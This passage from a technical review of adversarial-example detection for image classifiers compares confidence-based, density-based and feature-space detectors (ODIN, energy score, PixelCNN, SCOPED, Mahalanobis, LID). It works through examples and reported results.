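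Other researchers developed the disagreement rule without word vectors. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) proposes low consensus as a sign of an attack but leaves testing this to future work. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes two-member ensembles that learn to give uncertain predictions on attacked CIFAR-10 images, so that a threshold on uncertainty can detect those images. In *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (2020), five additional networks check the target's prediction.

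Later experiments also cast doubt on whether the meaning of the words matters. In *Exploring the Advantages of Dense-Vector to One-Hot Encoding of Intent Classes*, Pinhanez and Cavalin (2022) trained classifiers to recognise what a user is asking for and to reject sentences outside the known categories. Using random vectors instead of one-hot labels as class targets improved rejection by more than 20%, and on one dataset random vectors also beat vectors based on knowledge of the subject. Pinhanez and Cavalin found the good random vectors by trial and error, so the results may overstate the benefit.

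Whether the labels carried meaning made little difference to robustness either. In *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trained networks to output a spectrogram (a picture of sound) of the spoken class name. Under white-box FGSM, these networks labelled more CIFAR images correctly than networks with ordinary labels. Networks trained on spectrograms cut into 64 slices and shuffled also beat ordinary labels, and those trained on random matrices did about as well. These results concern correct classification, not detection, and the attacks may have suited the ordinary labels better, as they did in Saito and Roy's experiment.

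Shalev and colleagues mentioned random vectors as future work. Two of them returned to the idea in Shalev, Shalev and Keshet (2020), *Redesigning the classification layer by randomizing the class representation vectors*, where they fixed random class vectors before training. They report higher accuracy and better separation between classes, with no loss of robustness to ordinary image corruptions. Testing the 2018 detector with random vectors in place of word vectors would show whether the word vectors are necessary.

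## Do classifier confidence and input density reveal the attack?

A confidence-based detector uses only the target classifier's output, so it catches attacks that leave the target with low confidence in its label but misses those that produce a wrong label with high confidence. A density-based detector measures how typical the image is of the training images, without using the classifier. It misses attacks whose perturbations are small compared with the ordinary differences between clean images, and it also flags harmless noise.

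### Three confidence scores

Softmax confidence, the score of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the largest softmax probability, $\max_i p_i$.

ODIN changes this in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, and it adjusts the image before computing the final score:

$$S_T(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \log S_T(x))$$

The detector uses $S_T(\tilde{x})$. With $K$ classes and a large $T$, the score before the adjustment is approximately

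$$S_T(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. Ordinary softmax confidence is squeezed against 1 for most clean images, but the gap between the highest and the average logit still differs between them.

ODIN moves every pixel by a small $\eta$ to make the predicted label more probable. This is the reverse of FGSM, which moves every pixel to make the correct label less probable. ODIN relies on this step raising the network's confidence more for in-distribution images than for outliers. But if an attack has already changed the predicted label, the step raises confidence in the wrong label.

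The energy score is

$$S_E(x) = T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$$

With $T = 1$, the energy score equals the highest logit minus the logarithm of the softmax confidence. Unlike softmax confidence, it depends on the overall level of the logits, so adding 10 to every logit raises the energy score by 10 and leaves the confidence unchanged. An image with logits of −1, 3 and −2 has a softmax confidence of 0.98 and an energy score of 3.0. An image with logits of 4, 2 and 1 has a confidence of 0.84 and an energy score of 4.2. The first image is therefore more normal than the second by softmax confidence but less normal by energy score.

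### How far past the decision boundary?

FGSM and PGD raise the loss $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. The derivative of this loss with respect to a logit is $p_y - 1$ for the correct class and $p_i$ for any other class $i$. Raising the loss therefore means lowering the correct logit and raising the others, especially that of the wrong class that is already most probable.

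The loss has no upper limit, so an iterative attack keeps increasing it after the label has changed. At the clean logits of 4, 2 and 1, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the first two logits are −0.16 and 0.11. At logits of 1, 6 and 1, the network already gives the wrong label a probability of 98.7%, but the derivatives are −0.99 and 0.99, so the loss is more sensitive to these logits than it was at the start. DeepFool, an attack that searches for the closest adversarial example, stops near the decision boundary and should leave confidence low.

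A transferred attack may do either. Suppose the surrogate and the target both assign logits of 4, 2 and 1 to a clean image, and the perturbation changes the surrogate's logits to −1, 8 and 1. The target's logits move in the same direction, but only part of the way. The table uses $T = 10$ for the second score and omits ODIN's adjustment of the image.

| Share that reaches the target | Target's logits | Softmax confidence | Confidence at $T = 10$ | Energy score |
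|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean) | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.391 | 4.17 |
| 10% | 3.5, 2.6, 1 | 0.67 | 0.371 | 3.90 |
| 20% | 3, 3.2, 1 | 0.52 | 0.359 | 3.86 |
| 40% | 2, 4.4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.400 | 4.52 |
| 100% | −1, 8, 1 | 0.999 | 0.525 | 8.00 |

When less than about 18% of the shift reaches the target, the attack lowers softmax confidence but doesn't change the label. Between 18% and about 36%, the attack succeeds, but the target is less confident than it was on the clean image. Confidence returns to its clean value at about 36%, and beyond that the attacked image looks more normal than the clean one on all three scores.

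A surrogate's gradient contains no information about where the target's boundary lies. The attacker can raise the surrogate's confidence in a wrong label almost to certainty while the target remains uncertain, because only part of the effect transfers. A stronger transfer method or a larger $\epsilon$ would push more images past the point where the target's confidence recovers.

Two results described earlier fit this account. Shalev and colleagues' softmax ensemble had a high AUROC on transferred FGSM images, whereas softmax confidence flagged almost none of the images when Chen and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-100 network directly with PGD. The networks, datasets and attacks all differed, so the contrast can't be attributed to transfer alone. ODIN and the energy score have the same weakness in principle, since both rise with the winning logit. In Kozyra and Reinert's 2026 tests, the energy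 score and softmax confidence both had an AUROC below 0.5 on attacked images.

### Uncertainty-aware models attacked through a proxy

If one network can be confidently wrong, a natural remedy is a model built to represent its own uncertainty. Penrod and colleagues compared six such models in 2022:

- a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights
- SWAG, which approximates that distribution from weights recorded during training
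- a deep ensemble of separately trained networks
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and repeats the prediction
- DUQ and SNGP, single networks designed to be less certain far from the training data.

They attacked a proxy trained to imitate each target, using PGD with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and gave the resulting images to the target. The results for MNIST were:

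| Target | Proxy's accuracy under attack | Target's accuracy under attack | Average length of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 5.89% | 90.20% | 2.70 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.50% | 85.92% | 10.92 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.77% | 90.39% | 3.30 |
| SWAG | 8.47% | 37.76% | 12.41 |
| DUQ | 2.16% | 43.53% | 8.74 |
| SNGP | 3.45% | 85.48% | 4.18 |

The attack fooled every proxy almost completely, but four of the six targets still labelled at least 85% of the images correctly. Training a proxy on the target's outputs therefore does not guarantee that the attack transfers.

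The ranking of the targets is of limited use because some faced perturbations more than four times as long as others. Penrod and colleagues had tuned each attack until it fooled the proxies to a similar degree. The three models with the shortest perturbations all did well, but the deep ensemble stayed at 85.92% even under perturbations of length 10.92. That is a very large change. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, it would correspond to a root-mean-square change of 0.39 across an MNIST image's 784 pixels.

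For detection, they compared ways of combining several predictions into one uncertainty score. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. One score averages the entropies of the predictions, and another takes the entropy of the average prediction. If two networks both assign 50% to each of two classes, both scores are 0.69. If one network assigns 90% to the first class and the other assigns it 10%, the average entropy is 0.33, but the entropy of the average prediction is still 0.69. A third score measures the disagreement between predictions directly.

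The best score depended on the shape of the data. On "half moons", two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, adversarial examples lay close to the decision boundary, and the average entropy was the most sensitive to them. When the data lay along a line within the plane, the attacked points tended to lie off the line, where the decision boundaries of separately trained networks differed. The two scores that respond to disagreement between networks did better in that case.

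Penrod and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that detecting attacks through uncertainty is "generally assured" for data near a low-dimensional surface, as natural images are thought to be. They plotted the uncertainties but gave no detection rate at a fixed false rejection rate, and the only images they attacked were handwritten digits. In the experiment with the line, they made the "attacks" by moving points at random by a chosen distance, without using a model's gradient. When they moved points along the line, every model was similarly vulnerable.

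### How a generative model assigns a likelihood

The points that had moved off the line were unusual regardless of the classifier's output. A density-based detector is meant to directly measure how unusual an input is, using a generative model trained only on clean images.

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used PixelCNN, a network that goes through an image one value at a time. At each position it outputs a probability for every brightness level from 0 to 255, given the values that come before. The likelihood of the image is the product of the probabilities of its actual values:

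$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The product is extremely small, so researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values. More likely images have lower figures. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.0 bits per dimension, which corresponds to a typical probability of 1/8 for each value. Because an image has 3,072 values, an increase of 0.1 bits per dimension makes the whole image about $2^{307}$ times less likely.

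Such a model can therefore detect changes that people can't see. In a patch of clear sky, the next pixel value is nearly always within a few levels of its neighbours. An FGSM perturbation of eight levels raises some values and lowers others, so two neighbours that used to be equal can end up 16 levels apart. PixelCNN gives such a jump a low probability, and many of these jumps together lower the probability of the whole image.

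To turn the likelihood into a decision, Song and colleagues ranked each new image among the $N$ training images. If $R$ training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{R + 1}{N + 1}$$

An image whose likelihood under PixelCNN matches or exceeds that of only 499 of the 50,000 training images has a p-value of about 1%. Flagging every image with a p-value below 5% should reject about 5% of clean images, provided that PixelCNN assigns similar likelihoods to new clean images and training images. This assumption held reasonably well, since the p-values of clean test images were nearly uniform.

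Song and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network directly, changing each pixel value by at most eight levels. Random noise, FGSM and iterative FGSM lowered the images' likelihood under PixelCNN enough for the p-values to work especially well. The likelihood shifted less under DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which look for the smallest perturbation that works. PixelCNN had no information about the attack or the classifier, so this detector should work about as well whether an attacker computes the gradient on the target or on a surrogate.

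The detector's strongest results are for random noise. At a cut-off of 4.5 bits, it would flag 175 of 10,000 clean test images and 9,874 of 10,000 images to which Song and colleagues had added random changes of up to eight levels. The classifier still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% of the clean ones, so the detector would have rejected nearly all of the noisy images that the classifier labelled correctly.

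This also weakens their explanation of why attacks work. They argued that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because the images lie where training images are rare, but the noisy images lay there too and reduced accuracy only slightly. In reply, they described a classifier that gives a random label to any image above 4.5 bits. It would be about 90.6% accurate on clean images and 11.0% accurate on noisy ones. This shows that good performance on clean images doesn't guarantee resistance to noise, but it doesn't explain why real networks withstand random noise and fail under FGSM. Most attacked images may have low density without that being the reason they fool classifiers.

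Kozyra and Reinert found that likelihood-based scores were also insensitive to harm when the changes were larger. Shifting MNIST digits sideways left a classifier's accuracy unchanged and rotating them reduced it, but the scores did not distinguish shifted digits from rotated ones.

### Moving images back to where data are dense

Song and colleagues also used PixelCNN to repair images. Their procedure, PixelDefend, replaces each pixel value in turn with the most probable value within 16 levels of the original. An ordinary classifier then labels the repaired image. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images labelled correctly under white-box FGSM.

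| Largest change (levels) | ResNet | ResNet with PixelDefend | VGG | VGG with PixelDefend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 73 | 60 | 80 |
| 8 | 15 | 46 | 46 | 62 |
| 16 | 11 | 24 | 30 | 52 |

Accuracy on clean images fell as a result, from 92% to about 85% for the ResNet and from 89% to 82% for the VGG network. The first row is the most relevant to a test at $\epsilon = 0.007$, which is close to two levels. In that row, raising the likelihood of the attacked images restored many of the correct labels, so the improbable part of the perturbation must have contributed to the errors.

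The gains disappeared under an attack designed for the combined system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports reducing accuracy with PixelDefend to 9% by changing pixel values by at most about eight levels.

### Higher likelihood for the wrong dataset

Low likelihood can be a reliable warning only if unfamiliar images receive it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that such images often don't. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10. It averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on SVHN house numbers, a dataset it was not trained on. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the typical house number was about $2^{3300}$ times more likely under the model than the typical CIFAR-10 image.

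They found the same with PixelCNN and variational autoencoders. It also happened when they trained Glow on clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, or trained it on faces and tested it on house numbers. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not favour CIFAR-10. Under Song and colleagues' ranking rule, most SVHN images would look like exceptionally normal CIFAR-10 images, so the detector would accept them.

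Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the variance of the data. The earlier Gaussian example shows how this works. There, each of 3,072 values had a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose a second set of images has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.05. Its images lie closer to the mean, where the density is highest, and the average log density is higher by

$$\frac{3072 \times (0.1^2 - 0.05^2)}{2 \times 0.1^2} = 1152$$

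That is about 0.54 bits per dimension in favour of the wrong dataset. Images with less variation than the training images can therefore have a higher likelihood.

A small perturbation usually adds variation, which lowers the likelihood, so this failure doesn't directly hide an FGSM attack. But clean images vary widely in likelihood, and that can hide one. An image of a plain background might start at 2.5 bits per dimension and a picture of dense foliage at 4.3. With a cut-off of 4.5, the foliage would be flagged after an increase of only 0.2 bits, but the plain image could rise by almost 2 bits without being flagged. A perturbation of two levels might therefore go unnoticed in most images even if it lowered the likelihood of every one. Song and colleagues' 4.5-bit result used noise of up to eight levels, so it doesn't show how well the detector works at two.

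Attacks that raise the likelihood are even harder to detect. Song and colleagues noted that PixelCNN easily detects perturbations that make an image less probable, but not those that make it more probable.

### Reconstruction error

Comparing each image with a cleaned-up version of itself can reduce the differences between clean images. A variational autoencoder can produce this version. Its encoder network compresses the image into a short code, and its decoder network rebuilds an image $\hat{x}$ from the code. After training on clean images, the two networks should reproduce ordinary content well but be unable to store an unfamiliar perturbation. The detector flags an image if its reconstruction error, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, is large.

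Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ of $\pm\epsilon$ per value has no effect on the reconstruction. For an image with $n$ values, the error becomes

$$\|x + \delta - \hat{x}\|^2 = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + 2\,\delta \cdot (x - \hat{x}) + n\epsilon^2$$

The middle term averages zero if the perturbation is unrelated to the original error. If the autoencoder's usual error on a 32 by 32 colour image is 0.05 per value, the total squared error for a clean image is 7.68. An attack with $\epsilon = 8/255$ adds about 3.0, or 39%, which should often be detectable. An attack with $\epsilon = 2/255$ adds only 0.19, or 2.5%, and the totals for clean images probably vary by much more than that.

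A better autoencoder would reconstruct clean inputs with less error, but if its code is long enough to store every fine detail, it can also store the perturbation, and the reconstruction error no longer reveals it. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) describes reconstruction methods as brittle because they depend on carefully tuning how much information passes through.

A detector can also look for the perturbation in the image's frequencies. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, ranging from broad changes in brightness to variation between neighbouring pixels. Natural photographs have most of their energy in the broad patterns, while a perturbation that switches sign from pixel to pixel has much of its energy in the fine ones. A variational autoencoder can model both frequencies and pixels, so a detector can check the reconstruction error in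 each. A perturbation that adds 2.5% to the total pixel error may account for a much larger share of the error in the finest patterns, unless the autoencoder already blurs fine detail in clean images.

*Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports results for a detector that used an image's Fourier spectrum and entropy, without reconstruction. The detector reached 99% accuracy on FGSM and PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 50% on DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet, which is chance level if half the images are clean. Both the attacks and the dataset changed, so we can't tell which caused the drop. The 99% accuracy may also be partly due to training, since a detector trained on attacked images can pick up the particular texture of a sign-based perturbation.

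### The gradient of the log density

Diffusion models offer a third kind of density-based detector. To build one, researchers add random noise to training images and train a network to remove it. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and $D(x)$ is the best possible estimate of the clean image behind a noisy image $x$, then

$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(x) = \frac{D(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy images. The gradient points in the direction where the density rises fastest, from the noisy image towards its denoised version. Statisticians call this gradient the "score", which is unrelated to a detector score.

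The length of the gradient is informative because an unusual image often needs a large correction, but it has no natural scale. Barkley and colleagues divide its square by a measure of curvature. Let $s(x) = -\nabla \log p(x)$, and let $\kappa(x)$ be the sum, over all pixel values, of how fast each component of $s$ changes as that value changes. Their statistic is

$$T(x) = \frac{\|s(x)\|^2}{\kappa(x)}$$

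For images drawn from $p$, the numerator and the denominator have the same average, so $T$ should be close to 1. In the Gaussian example with $d$ values of standard deviation $\sigma$, $T = \|x - \mu\|^2 / (d\sigma^2)$. $T$ is near 1 for ordinary images, 0 for the mean image, and 0.25 on average for the low-variance dataset. Likelihood ranks the mean image and the low-variance images as the most normal, but $T$ shows that both are unusual.

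In that example, switching to $T$ makes an attack neither easier nor harder to detect, because $T$ is the squared length divided by a constant. Switching does matter when clean images vary less in some directions than in others. In the earlier case where a tenth of the directions had a standard deviation of 0.005, a perturbation of 1/255 raised the density-based sum by about 2.5 standard deviations. The same perturbation raises $T$ from 1 to about 1.6, or 7.6 of its standard deviations. The density-based sum divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction, while $\|s\|^2$ divides it by the variance squared and so gives more weight to directions in which clean images hardly vary. With exact gradients, a detector based on $T$ would catch nearly every attacked image, compared with about 78% for the density-based sum. A trained diffusion model only approximates the gradient,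 and its errors may well be largest in the directions where there is little variation to learn from.

Computing $\kappa$ exactly would be slow, so Barkley and colleagues estimate it from the network's response to a small change in a random direction. They record the values of $T$ for clean images, fit a smooth curve to the distribution, and flag an image if its value is rare, whether high or low. They do this at two noise levels and keep the more suspicious result. The lower level preserves fine detail, while the higher one preserves mostly coarse structure, so an FGSM perturbation should be easier to detect at the lower level.

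The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. The two-sided test flags inputs whose likelihoods are far above or below the average for clean inputs.

| Detector | SVHN | CelebA (faces) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood from a diffusion model | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 |
| Two-sided likelihood test with Glow | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.548 |
| SCOPED | 0.814 | 0.940 | 0.477 |

The first row shows the same failure that Nalisnick and colleagues found, but in a newer kind of model. Both two-sided methods largely correct it for SVHN, and SCOPED needs only a few passes through the network, compared with about 1,000 for the diffusion likelihood. None of the three methods separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes.

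SCOPED's diffusion model was trained on faces, even when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution data, so its gradient described the density of face photographs. Barkley and colleagues used CIFAR-10 only to record which values of $T$ were normal. The method may still detect attacks, since faces and trucks have similar fine-scale statistics, but it does not measure the density of the classifier's training images. Barkley and colleagues tested it on pairs of datasets and on data from simulated robots, but not on attacked images. In Kozyra and Reinert's later comparison, SCOPED had the highest AUROC of any detector on attacked ImageNet images.

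## Do distances in a network's embedding space reveal the attack?

The detectors described so far use either the classifier's output or the image's pixels. Between the two, each layer of the network turns the image into a vector of activations, called a feature embedding. A detector can measure how far this embedding lies from those of clean training images. A tiny change to the pixels can move the embedding a long way, but a successful attack moves it towards the embeddings of the wrong class, where it may look normal again.

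### Small in pixels, large in features

In the earlier Gaussian example, where each of 3,072 pixel values had a standard deviation of 0.1, a perturbation of 2/255 was hard to detect from an image's density. Suppose that a network computes a feature as a weighted sum of those values, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Over clean images, the feature has a standard deviation of

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.055$$

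If the signs of the perturbation all match the signs of the weights, it shifts the feature by

$$0.01 \times \frac{2}{255} \times 3072 \approx 0.24$$

This is more than four standard deviations, so the feature reveals an attack that the pixel density would miss. Random signs would typically shift the feature by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so harmless noise of the same size would not be flagged.

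A transferred perturbation is amplified less. If 60% of its signs match the target's weights, as in the earlier example, the net shift is a fifth as large, or about 0.9 standard deviations. A detector that uses the target's features to catch white-box attacks may therefore do worse on transferred ones.

### Why the last layer can hide the attack

The classifier chooses its label from the last hidden layer's features, so an attacked image of a truck gets the label "ship" only if those features resemble a ship's more than a truck's. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) tracked a few MNIST digits through an iterative attack. At each step, they estimated how densely training images of the original class and of the wrong class surrounded the digit in that layer. The original class's density fell as the wrong class's rose, and the two usually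 crossed near the step where the label changed.

How well distance detects an attack depends on where the image's features end up. If an attack on a truck image moves its features away from those of other trucks but leaves them far from those of ships, distance reveals the attack. If the features end up close to those of ships but near the decision boundary, the classifier's low confidence may reveal it instead. If they end up among the ship features and far from the boundary, the attack can evade both checks.

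The way a classifier learns can make attacks easier or harder to detect from distances. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of each class cluster tightly around the class mean. Tight clusters make an outlying vector easier to detect, but a network that maps nearly every input close to some class mean may do the same to an attacked one.

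The attack's loss does not constrain the earlier layers in this way. Their features only have to lead to the wrong answer and needn't resemble those of a real ship, which is a reason to measure distances there too.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that measures distances at several layers. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the feature vector of image $x$ at layer $\ell$, with the activations of each channel averaged over the image. From the clean training images, the detector's builder computes the mean of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

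$$\mu_{\ell,c} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f_\ell(x_i), \qquad \Sigma_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f_\ell(x_i)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)\big(f_\ell(x_i)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^\top$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$, and $N$ is the total. The score at layer $\ell$ is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$M_\ell(x) = \max_c \Big[-\big(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1} \big(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)\Big]$$

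The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much clean features vary in it. Suppose a layer has only two features. The truck mean is (0, 0) and the ship mean is (6, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a standard deviation of 2, the second has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared distance to the ships is then

$$\frac{(a-6)^2}{4} + \frac{b^2}{0.25}$$

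for an image with features $(a, b)$. If the features are Gaussian, 95% of clean ships have a squared distance below 6.0.

| Image | Features | Ordinary distance to the ship mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ship | (9, 0) | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| Attacked truck | (5, 2) | 2.2 | 16.25 |
| Truck under a stronger attack | (6, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.16 |

The attacked truck in the second row looks more normal than the clean ship by ordinary distance, but less normal by Mahalanobis distance, because ships rarely differ from one another in the second feature. But the truck in the last row looks more normal than most ships by either measure.

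The detector then adjusts the image, as ODIN does. It moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises $M_\ell$ and computes the score again. Finally, it adds up the layers:

$$S(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$$

Logistic regression fits the weights $\alpha_\ell$ to examples of normal and abnormal images. A layer that doesn't separate the two groups gets a weight near zero.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by noting that, if each class is Gaussian and all classes share a covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. The converse doesn't follow, since a softmax classifier can also work well on features that aren't Gaussian. As further support, they labelled CIFAR-10 images by the nearest class mean and got 94.13% right with a ResNet, compared with 93.61% for its softmax output. This shows that the distances separate the classes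 well, but it doesn't show that they measure how rare an image is.

Their measurements support using earlier layers. For DeepFool attacks on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, distances from earlier blocks separated attacked images from clean ones better than distances from the last block did.

### Fitting the weights on one attack and testing on others

Lee and colleagues used a tenth of the test images to fit the weights and the rest for evaluation. The fitting data contained clean images, attacked images and images with random noise, and they counted the noisy images as normal. All the attacks used the gradients of the classifier under test.

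The table shows AUROCs for the ResNet, in percent. In the "same attack" columns, the logistic regression learned from the attack in that row. In the "FGSM" columns, it learned only from FGSM images. BIM is another name for I-FGSM, and CW is Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Attack tested | CIFAR-10, same attack | CIFAR-10, FGSM | SVHN, same attack | SVHN, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.94 | 99.94 | 99.62 | 99.62 |
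| BIM | 99.57 | 98.91 | 97.15 | 95.39 |
| DeepFool | 91.57 | 78.06 | 95.73 | 72.20 |
| CW | 95.84 | 93.90 | 92.15 | 86.73 |

The weights learned from FGSM transferred well to BIM, which repeats the same kind of step. They transferred much less well to DeepFool, where AUROC fell by 13.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 23.5 on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, AUROC fell by no more than about three points for any attack.

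These perturbations were large. The average FGSM change was 0.25, but Lee and colleagues don't give the pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, that would be 64 brightness steps. If they first divided the pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.2, as is common for CIFAR-10, it would be about 13 steps. Either change is far larger than the 0.007 in Shalev and colleagues' test. When Chen and colleagues tested changes of one brightness step, a Mahalanobis detector flagged attacked CIFAR-10 images only slightly more often than clean ones.

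### What it means to train on attacks

The Mahalanobis detector uses clean images to estimate its class means and covariances, but it uses attacked images to fit its layer weights. The complete detector is therefore partly a classifier trained to recognise particular attacks. Its AUROC on those attacks doesn't measure how well it will detect an attack that wasn't in the fitting data.

Logistic regression may also give a layer a negative weight. The detector can then flag images because their features are unusually typical, which some attacks cause, as in the last row of the two-dimensional example. A detector built from clean images alone would usually accept these images. But another attack may have the opposite effect on the features, so a detector fitted to one attack can fail on another. Lee and colleagues tested this on an older detector that combines feature density with softmax confidence.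 For BIM attacks on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 96.80% when they fitted it on BIM and 3.10% when they fitted it on FGSM.

The Mahalanobis detector can fail in the same way. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi et al., 2026) compares a version tuned for each attack with a second version that assumes no knowledge of the attack. Both had the same AUROC on FGSM, so the second version probably learned its weights from FGSM. On a ResNet-34 attacked with PGD at $\epsilon = 8/255$, the tuned version had an AUROC of 91.52% and the second version had 13.14%. The failure depends on the network, since both versions scored above 97% on PGD with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network.

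Feinman and colleagues raised this problem in 2017, objecting that an earlier detector learned from only a subset of possible attacks and that nobody knew how complete the subset was. Their own best detector also learned from attacked images, though it only had to learn weights for two inputs.

A detector tuned on attacked inputs can be worse at detecting OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues tuned their detector for ordinary outliers once with examples of the outliers and once with FGSM images instead. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with LSUN scenes as the outliers, switching to FGSM images lowered the AUROC from 98.2% to 82.3%. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC barely changed. Karunanayake and colleagues note in their survey that such methods detect both kinds of input but use different parameters for each. The unified framework therefore usually produces separate detectors for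 attacked and OOD inputs.

### Density and nearest neighbours in feature space

Feinman and colleagues measured density without assuming that the classes are Gaussian. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features in the last hidden layer. Their kernel density adds up the closeness of $x$ to every training image $x_i$ in the predicted class:

$$K(x) = \sum_{i} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

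The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly an image's contribution to the density fades with distance. FGSM lowered this density for 95.6% of MNIST images but only 70.1% of CIFAR-10 images, although the average CIFAR-10 perturbation was equivalent to about 13 brightness steps per pixel value. If FGSM had no systematic effect on density, about half of the images would have a lower density after the attack.

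Density in the embedding space fell for more images when the attack went further. An iterative attack that continued well past the decision boundary lowered it for 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images, but raised the network's uncertainty, measured with Monte Carlo dropout, for only 4.0%. The network labeled most of these images confidently even though their features were in a sparsely populated region. An attack can move an image far past the boundary without bringing it close to real members of the wrong class.

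Feinman and colleagues then combined density and uncertainty in a logistic regression. Its AUROC on FGSM was 90.57% for MNIST, 89.04% for SVHN and 72.23% for CIFAR-10. Half of the normal group were images with random noise as large as the attack's perturbation, so the detector had to distinguish attacks from both noisy and clean images.

A simpler alternative is the average distance from an image's features to those of its $k$ nearest training images. It makes no assumption about the shape of each class, but *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives a constructed example where this measure fails. A normal point and an adversarial point have the same average distance to their 50 neighbours and the same kernel density, and differ only in how those neighbours are arranged.

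ViM also measures distance, but from a subspace instead of individual images. It finds the directions in which training features vary most and measures the length of the part of a new feature vector that lies outside them. After scaling, that length becomes the logit of an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, which the softmax includes alongside the real classes. ViM was designed to detect ordinary outliers, not attacks. An attack that changes features only within the main directions would leave the extra logit unchanged and could lower its softmax probability by raising a wrong class's logit.

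### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues proposed measuring how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat surface, doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours. In ten dimensions, it takes in about 1,000 times as many. The estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

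where $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour. If four neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is about 1.7. If they are at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is about 8.5, because neighbours in a high-dimensional space tend to be at nearly equal distances. In Ma and colleagues' example with two points, the estimate was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

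They expected attacked images to have a higher LID for two reasons. The perturbation can change an image in every pixel direction, while clean images probably vary in far fewer, and an attacked image is likely to have neighbours from several classes. Their detector computes LID at every layer from samples of 100 clean images and combines the results with logistic regression.

On FGSM, LID had an AUROC of 96.89% for MNIST, 97.61% for SVHN and 82.38% for CIFAR-10. Kernel density alone scored 78.12%, 70.39% and 64.92% in the same test, with noisy images included in the normal group for both methods. Lee and colleagues later reported at least 98% for LID on CIFAR-10 with other networks and their own FGSM settings, so the result doesn't depend on the method alone.

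Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) separated attacked CIFAR-10 images best at the deepest layers, whereas Lee and colleagues' distances worked better at earlier ones. The networks and attacks differed, but the results may also differ because the scores measure different things. An attack that moves an image's features close to the wrong class's mean shortens the distance to that mean, but LID can stay high if the neighbours there come from more than one class.

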